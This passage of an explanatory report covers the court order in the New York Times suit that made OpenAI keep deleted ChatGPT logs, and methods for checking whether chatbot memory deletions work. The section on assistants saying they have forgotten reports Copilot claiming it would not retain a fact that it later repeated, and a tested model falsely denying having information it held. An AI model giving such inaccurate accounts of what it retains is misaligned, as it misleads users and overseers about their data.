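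Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein found that ChatGPT users have a weaker claim to privacy than people who were wiretapped, because they gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI keeps them in the normal course of business. He also found no precedent that requires a court to choose the least intrusive way of getting evidence. According to a law firm's analysis in Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), if a company offers to run the searches itself and pass on the results, its opponent can object that the company would then control the evidence.

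Stein's reasoning fits chats that users kept, but it fits deleted chats much less well, because OpenAI would have erased those in the normal course of business if the court had let it. If the publishers ever asked for the set-aside chats, users would have a better argument than the one Stein rejected.

OpenAI says it gives the publishers access to the 20 million chats under tight controls designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case.

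The sample still includes many people's conversations. If OpenAI drew it at random from 20 billion conversations, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 500 of those conversations had about a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample. Deleting early helped, because a 2023 chat that a user deleted in 2024 and OpenAI erased on schedule could not be in a sample drawn in 2025.

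In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to block copies of protected books and news articles, so they should better show what ChatGPT would reproduce in its early months. Their number equals the combined size of the sets of 78 million and 10 million conversations that OpenAI had compiled for its own research.

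Claude users have been in a similar position. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) noted that Anthropic had offered to produce five million pairs of prompts and replies, without first filtering them for relevance, in a copyright case brought against it by music publishers. OpenAI argued that a voluntary offer sets no precedent, but it makes little difference to Claude users whether Anthropic volunteered the data or a judge ordered it to hand them over.

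### The sanctions motion

In their sanctions motion of July 2026, the publishers accuse OpenAI of knowingly violating the preservation order. They say OpenAI kept deleting logs after 13 May 2025 and therefore had to replace about 5% of the 20 million chats in the sample.

OpenAI replaced another 731,402 logs because of what it called a processing error. The two figures total about 1.7 million, or just under 9% of the sample, somewhat less than the 10% and "over two million logs" given elsewhere in the motion. More importantly, the publishers say the replacements left the final sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web to answer a question. They say the sample is their main source of such conversations.

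The publishers' harshest claim is that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and took no steps. They base this on Vincent Monaco's testimony, but the key answers are blacked out. The claim is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which the publishers themselves entered into. That agreement refers to data "already preserved and segregated" and to separate tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order, so OpenAI evidently took some steps. The publishers may mean that it did nothing to protect a particular group of logs, such as older chats in compressed storage.

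OpenAI was still arguing about the size of the sample in July 2025 and delivered the sample on 15 December, so the deletions that spoiled it probably happened between late summer and December. Some may have come after 26 September, when the continuing duty to keep deleted chats had ended. If so, not every deletion broke the May order. That wouldn't fully excuse OpenAI, because it still had a general duty to preserve evidence, and chats already chosen for a court-supervised sample are plainly evidence.

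Wang had also expressed doubts at a hearing in February 2026, before the motion, when she spoke of "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with". A month later she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but let them use it for limited purposes. They also want the judge to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, instruct the jury accordingly and award them legal costs. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. Careless deletion can justify only milder measures.

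OpenAI replied in mid-August. According to MLex, it called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused the publishers of basing the request on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events. Neither summary includes OpenAI's explanation for the deleted sample logs, which matters most here. MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026) reports that Microsoft, also a defendant, filed its own response because it feared that penalties against OpenAI would hurt its defence.

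The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by late November 2026. OpenAI's account of the case lists court orders from August and October but no decision on sanctions. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the page to argue its side.

If a user deleted an old chat in October 2025 and OpenAI erased it within 30 days, OpenAI kept its promise to that user, but in light of the motion, the publishers could regard the erasure as destruction of evidence.

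### Whether the order was worth its cost

The order harmed users mostly by putting their privacy at risk. No public evidence suggests that anyone outside OpenAI has read a chat it kept under the order. But as long as a chat about someone's illness or immigration status exists, someone could steal it, or another court or a government could demand it. People had also deleted chats because OpenAI told them deletion worked, and those who did so before hearing of the order could not take back what they had written.

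OpenAI also told the court that full compliance would take months of engineering work, though the exact time and cost are blacked out. This gave it a self-interested reason to make its privacy argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Less is known about what the order achieved. It came almost 17 months after the lawsuit began, so it could not preserve chats that people deleted when they first heard about the lawsuit, which is the case Wang had imagined. It could preserve deleted chats only if people had waited until at least the spring of 2025 to delete them. The publishers' main evidence, the 20 million chats, came from logs that OpenAI kept regardless of the order.

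The order may have helped to answer whether deleted chats differed from those users kept. At a hearing on 27 May 2025, Wang backed OpenAI's proposal to test this by sampling, and OpenAI later searched some of its recent logs to do so. The result is blacked out in the publishers' motion. If it showed that people selectively deleted chats containing news articles, the order would look much better justified than it does from the public record.

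A test like that doesn't require every deleted chat. By the publishers' highest estimate, about 0.006% of chats bear on their claims. If people deleted those chats at the same rate as others, a random sample of 20 million deleted chats would contain about 1,200 of them, give or take roughly 70 by chance. If people deleted them often enough to double their share, the sample would contain about 2,400, a difference far too large to be chance. OpenAI could have kept and de-identified such a sample and erased the rest on schedule.

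Still, there is a good argument for the order. Deletion can't be undone, and if a judge waits for proof that deleted records matter, they may already be gone. Wang had also asked OpenAI in January for a less intrusive method, and by May it had not committed to one. OpenAI's later conduct over the sample, including its heavy redactions, doesn't suggest that the publishers were foolish to distrust it.

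This justifies a short freeze while the two sides worked out how to take a sample, but not four more months of keeping everything after Wang had endorsed a way to sample. On 27 May, the judge could have set an end date, exempted European requests rather than waiting until the autumn, and excluded the API, where the paywall theory never made much sense. OpenAI could have made its European argument properly when Wang asked for it.

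Other judges will probably look at how this case was handled. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025), it was the first of its kind to reach the stage where the parties exchange evidence. A court facing the same request could start with the sample, and could appoint someone other than the company to speak for the users.

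## Checking whether a deletion worked

The publishers suing OpenAI could question one of its employees under oath about deleted chats, but most people can check only the product's own screens, the assistant's replies and whatever the law makes the company disclose. If the deleted fact appears in any of these, the deletion has failed or hasn't finished, unless the fact came from somewhere else. If the fact doesn't appear, the user has learned less, and how much less depends on where the user looked.

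| Test, weakest first | What it can prove | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading the memory page | An entry is still there, or has gone from the page | Anything the page leaves out |
| Questioning the assistant in a new chat | The assistant can still use the fact | A copy that the software stores but doesn't use |
| Comparing exports from before and after | A chat or entry has gone from the download | Logs, backups and anything else outside the download |
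| Legal access request | The company has formally stated what it holds | De-identified copies, and data the company fails to find |
| Independent audit | The fact has gone from the systems the auditor searched | Systems outside the audit |

Rereading the memory page is quick and catches the common mistake of deleting a chat but leaving the memory entry. An entry's absence from the page is stronger evidence of deletion in Claude, where Anthropic says the list covers everything Claude remembers, than in ChatGPT, whose summary can omit details. A second check after a month is worthwhile because the software may have rebuilt the entry from a chat the user missed.

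### Questioning the assistant in a new chat

A good test question gives the assistant a reason to use the deleted fact without mentioning it. Someone who has deleted a memory about moving to Lisbon could ask for a nearby dentist. Asking "Am I moving to Lisbon?" supplies the answer and puts Lisbon back into the chat history.

One clean reply proves little, because an assistant doesn't use every memory every time. If a surviving memory would show in one relevant reply in five, each reply has a 0.8 chance of being clean anyway. If replies are independent, the chance that 14 in a row are clean is:

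0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

So 14 clean replies leave about a 4% chance of having missed a surviving memory. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| A surviving memory shows in | Chance that 14 replies all miss it | Replies needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reply in 2 | 0.006% | 5 |
| 1 reply in 5 | 4.4% | 14 |
| 1 reply in 20 | 49% | 59 |
| 1 reply in 100 | 87% | 299 |

The chance that the memory survived depends on both the 4% and how likely the deletion seemed to have failed before the test. If the user thought beforehand that the deletion had a one in ten chance of failing, 14 clean replies would lower that to about one in 200.

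Users don't know how often ChatGPT's replies will mention a stored detail such as Lisbon. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the answer, which depends on the question and probably on the model version and whatever else is stored. Users can estimate the rate by asking the same questions before the deletion and counting the replies that mention it. But the deletion may leave a vaguer trace, such as half a line in a summary, that comes up less often than the original entry did.

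Replies aren't fully independent either. If the software doesn't link dentists to the Lisbon entry, it will probably miss the entry every time, so 14 questions about dentists may be little more useful than one. It is better to ask about different subjects, such as phone plans, language lessons and the weather in June.

In ChatGPT, a temporary chat in "Personalized" mode suits this test because it can use existing memories but doesn't create new ones. OpenAI doesn't list past chats among the things this mode uses, so it's also worth asking a few questions in ordinary chats, which the user can delete afterwards. Claude's incognito chats and Gemini's temporary chats don't work for this test because they don't draw on memory.

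Asking about specific facts reveals more of what remains after a deletion than asking a general question. In *ForgetMeNot*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave ChatGPT 83 facts about an invented person, then deleted the chats but not its memory. Asking what it remembered about the user recovered 31% of the facts, while asking about each fact separately recovered 71%.

### Lucky guesses and second sources

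A correct answer after a deletion can be a guess. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking the test questions to models that had no memory of the facts. These models got about a third of the questions about two invented authors right, probably because the questions contained hints. On questions about invented people's jobs, families and pets, they got 1% to 2% right. An assistant that still answers a third of the first set correctly after a deletion may therefore have forgotten everything, but a similar score on the second set would be strong evidence that it hadn't.

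A deleted fact can also reappear from a source the user didn't think of. If someone deletes their name from memory and ChatGPT still uses it, ChatGPT may be reading the account name, which OpenAI says it can do when "Reference chat history" is on. A service may still suggest a Lisbon dentist because a connected inbox contains the flight confirmation, or because the user is in Lisbon and the service knows their rough location.

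Gemini users can compare replies with "Try without personalization", and ChatGPT users can do so by asking the same questions in an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat. If Lisbon comes up there just as often, memory is probably not the cause.

A user can also test the deletion controls with an invented fact before trusting them with a real one. For example, they could mention a boat called Quelvanta in one chat, wait until ChatGPT remembers it, delete the chat and the memory, and then ask for the boat's name. ChatGPT could not guess the name or find it in the user's email. This tests whether the controls work, but not whether the user has found every copy of the Lisbon fact.

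### When the assistant replies that it has forgotten

A chatbot can reply "I've forgotten that" even if it hasn't deleted anything. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, from August 2026, a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it would not retain the information, but later mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of request on a larger scale in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. They wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, and ran them through six memory systems that developers can add to a language model. They also tested models that received the whole conversation as input. Each conversation had a second version in which small talk replaced the requests, so they could tell whether a system had forgotten a fact or never stored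 it.

To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact it was asked to delete, even under five kinds of trick question, while keeping unrelated facts and still learning new ones. No system met this standard for more than 1.5% of the requests, and most never met it. The standard is strict, since one slip fails the whole request, but scores were low mainly because most of the systems had no way to delete anything in response to a message. Some stored the request like any other remark. ChatGPT and Claude do accept deletion requests in a message, so their results could be much better.

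The experiment also showed that a denial can be false. One model had the whole conversation in its input but failed 81 questions about facts nobody had asked it to forget. In 66 of those cases, it gave a blanket reply that it didn't have the information.

A request to forget a fact can make it easier to recall. Ohrimenko asked a small OpenAI model to forget a set of facts in its input, and its score on them rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact and moved it closer to the question.

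### Tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Jarin and colleagues ran their main deletion test on live products in June and July 2026, using free accounts. They invented two people and gave them unusual, hard-to-guess details. In one set of runs, the user mentioned the details in ordinary conversation. In another, the user pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". The researchers then deleted all the chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked for each detail, either directly or with an urgent or misleading pretext.

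| Replies that revealed a deleted fact | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats, direct questions | 26.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary chats, pretexts | 6.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Pasted text, direct questions | 28.3% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Pasted text, pretexts | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Average | 17.8% | 3.7% | 2.1% |

When the researchers had deleted only the chats, direct questions to ChatGPT about facts from ordinary conversation still succeeded 35% of the time. Deleting the saved memories as well lowered this only to 26.7%, while Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. ChatGPT therefore seems to have drawn mostly on something outside its saved list. This could be information its background process had taken from the chats, since the researchers' deletion steps don't mention the newer memory summary.

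The figures may also not reflect permanent failure rates. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats, so two days may have been too short. Jarin and colleagues don't describe a control account that was never given the facts, and an assistant could guess some of them, such as relationship status. The study used only two invented people, and the results varied widely. Under direct questioning, Copilot revealed 23.8% of facts in one set of runs and 1.9% in the other.

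Guessing can't explain everything, though, because ChatGPT still mentioned a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an American work visa. At least some deleted information evidently remained usable for two days.

The remaining messages can also reveal a deleted fact. Ohrimenko told Gemini about living in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted the messages that named the city. The replies about the Seine and the Louvre remained. When Ohrimenko asked in the same chat for help with a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the preferred location.

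### Copies that no question would reveal

Questioning an assistant can only detect information that it uses. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much questioning can miss. They wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations. At least one message stated each secret outright, and about eight ordinary messages together implied it. One secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. A reader could work this out from a contract, a company filing and some dinner plans.

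Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated the secret and everything the software had derived from them. They then tested the same model in two ways, with the memory system's own search and with all the surviving relevant records. In a system that retrieved whole sessions, the model answered correctly 17% to 29% of the time using the system's search, but 97% to 99% when given the records. Someone who tested that assistant by asking it questions would mostly have seen it fail, although its memory still held enough to answer correctly almost every time. The researchers planted those records deliberately, so the rates for real secrets may be much lower.

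In other cases, the software makes the surviving copy. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in conversations and had a model write summaries and facts from them. They then made the original messages unreadable. They could still recover something about 22 of the secrets, including 14 exact codes or names, from what the model had written. With a larger model, the figure was 67 out of 71.

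They also tested mem0, an open-source memory system, by storing messages with three secrets and then using its own search and delete functions to remove them. No active memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, so even 10,000 questions would presumably not have revealed them. All three were still in the database files, partly because mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history file. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google also kept deleted memories, users couldn't find out by questioning the chatbot, though this test doesn't show that they do.

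### Exports and access requests

An export shows stored data without relying on the assistant to mention it. Claude's export includes all memory data. A user can download one copy before deleting the Lisbon fact and another afterwards, then search both for "Lisbon", "Lisboa" and "Portugal". The first file should contain matches, which shows that the search works, and the second should contain none. The first file still contains the fact, so the user should delete it after the comparison.

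For ChatGPT, a memory's absence from an export is weaker evidence that it was deleted. The files that Dash and colleagues received contained conversations, lists of shared chats and ratings of replies, and the researchers traced saved memories through the conversation records. Deleting a conversation presumably removes its record from the export too, even if the memory remains.

An administrator of a Claude organisation can run the test with a dummy member account. The administrator gives the account an invented fact, asks someone who can run exports for a first export, deletes the chat and the memory entry, and then asks for a second export to compare with the first. Claude's audit log doesn't record individual memory edits, so it can't replace this comparison.

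A legal access request covers more than the export tool does. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask a company for a copy of all the personal data it holds about them, and ask why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it expects to keep it. The company has one to three months to answer, as with an erasure request. California gives residents a similar right, with a basic limit of 45 days.

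It makes sense to wait until the normal retention period ends before sending the request. Dash and colleagues' files included an identifier and a creation time for each conversation, so a user who exported the Lisbon chat before deleting it can quote these instead of repeating the fact. The request should name the less visible records, such as server logs, safety flags, feedback and anything derived from the chat, because the company may otherwise send little more than the user can already see in the account.

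The company's answer is still only its own statement, but it carries more weight than a chatbot's reply because a false answer could get a regulator involved. It won't cover de-identified copies that the company can no longer link to the person, and it may miss copies that the company's search tools don't reach.

### Independent audits

An auditor with access to the company's storage can look for copies that nobody uses. The simplest method, which Ameur and colleagues used on mem0, is to plant invented facts in test accounts, delete them through the normal controls, and search every database, log and backup once each retention period has passed.

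The auditor should also check a random sample of real deletions, because the company might treat test accounts differently. If 300 randomly chosen deletions are all complete, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of deletions fail, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This result covers only the systems the auditor could search.

The strictest test of a deletion compares the assistant with one that never received the fact. Ramesh (2026) tried this in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* by removing one exchange from the data a small open model computes as it reads a conversation. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. Yet a statistical attack could still distinguish some edited memories from ones that had never held the exchange, because the exchange had already influenced how the model processed later text. *Exact Record Omission in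 Delta Attention* (2026) reports a similar result on another model. Such a trace may not be enough to recover the fact, but it means the edited memory differs from one that never contained it.

Regulators can also demand internal records. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of what children had said to its voice assistant, Alexa, after parents had asked the company to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. Parents who checked only that the recordings were gone would presumably have thought the deletion had worked.

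Companies also commission their own security audits. A common type, SOC 2, tests whether a company follows the controls it has described. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report, and the audit may not cover every place where a chat might be stored.

### What companies would have to publish

For outsiders to confirm a company's claims about deletion, the company would have to release several kinds of record:

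1. A list of every kind of system that can hold users' text, including logs, backups, safety records and research sets, with a retention period for each.
2. Totals showing how many deletions users requested, how long they took, and how many items the company kept under each exception.
3. The results of tests with planted facts, including the failures, the waiting time, the model version and the results from a control account that never received the facts.
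4. An independent auditor's report that names the systems searched and those left out.

Users should also get a private receipt for each deletion, with the chat's identifier, the date each system erased it and any exception that applied. Auditors would also need a record of which memories and summaries the software made from each chat. Without it, they can't check that everything derived from a deleted chat is gone. The 2026 survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* lists how reliably deletions spread to derived records as an open question.

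Ameur and colleagues suggest building this record into the encryption. In their design, the key to each memory depends on the keys to everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including old copies in backups. In their tests, an attacker with all the files and remaining keys recovered none of the planted secrets. But the method also erases memories that used nothing from the message and were only written while it was in the input. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

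Even with these records, an auditor couldn't prove that no employee or contractor had made another copy. The receipts would also leave a small trace of the deleted chat, since they contain its identifier and dates, much like the record OpenAI already keeps of each erasure request.
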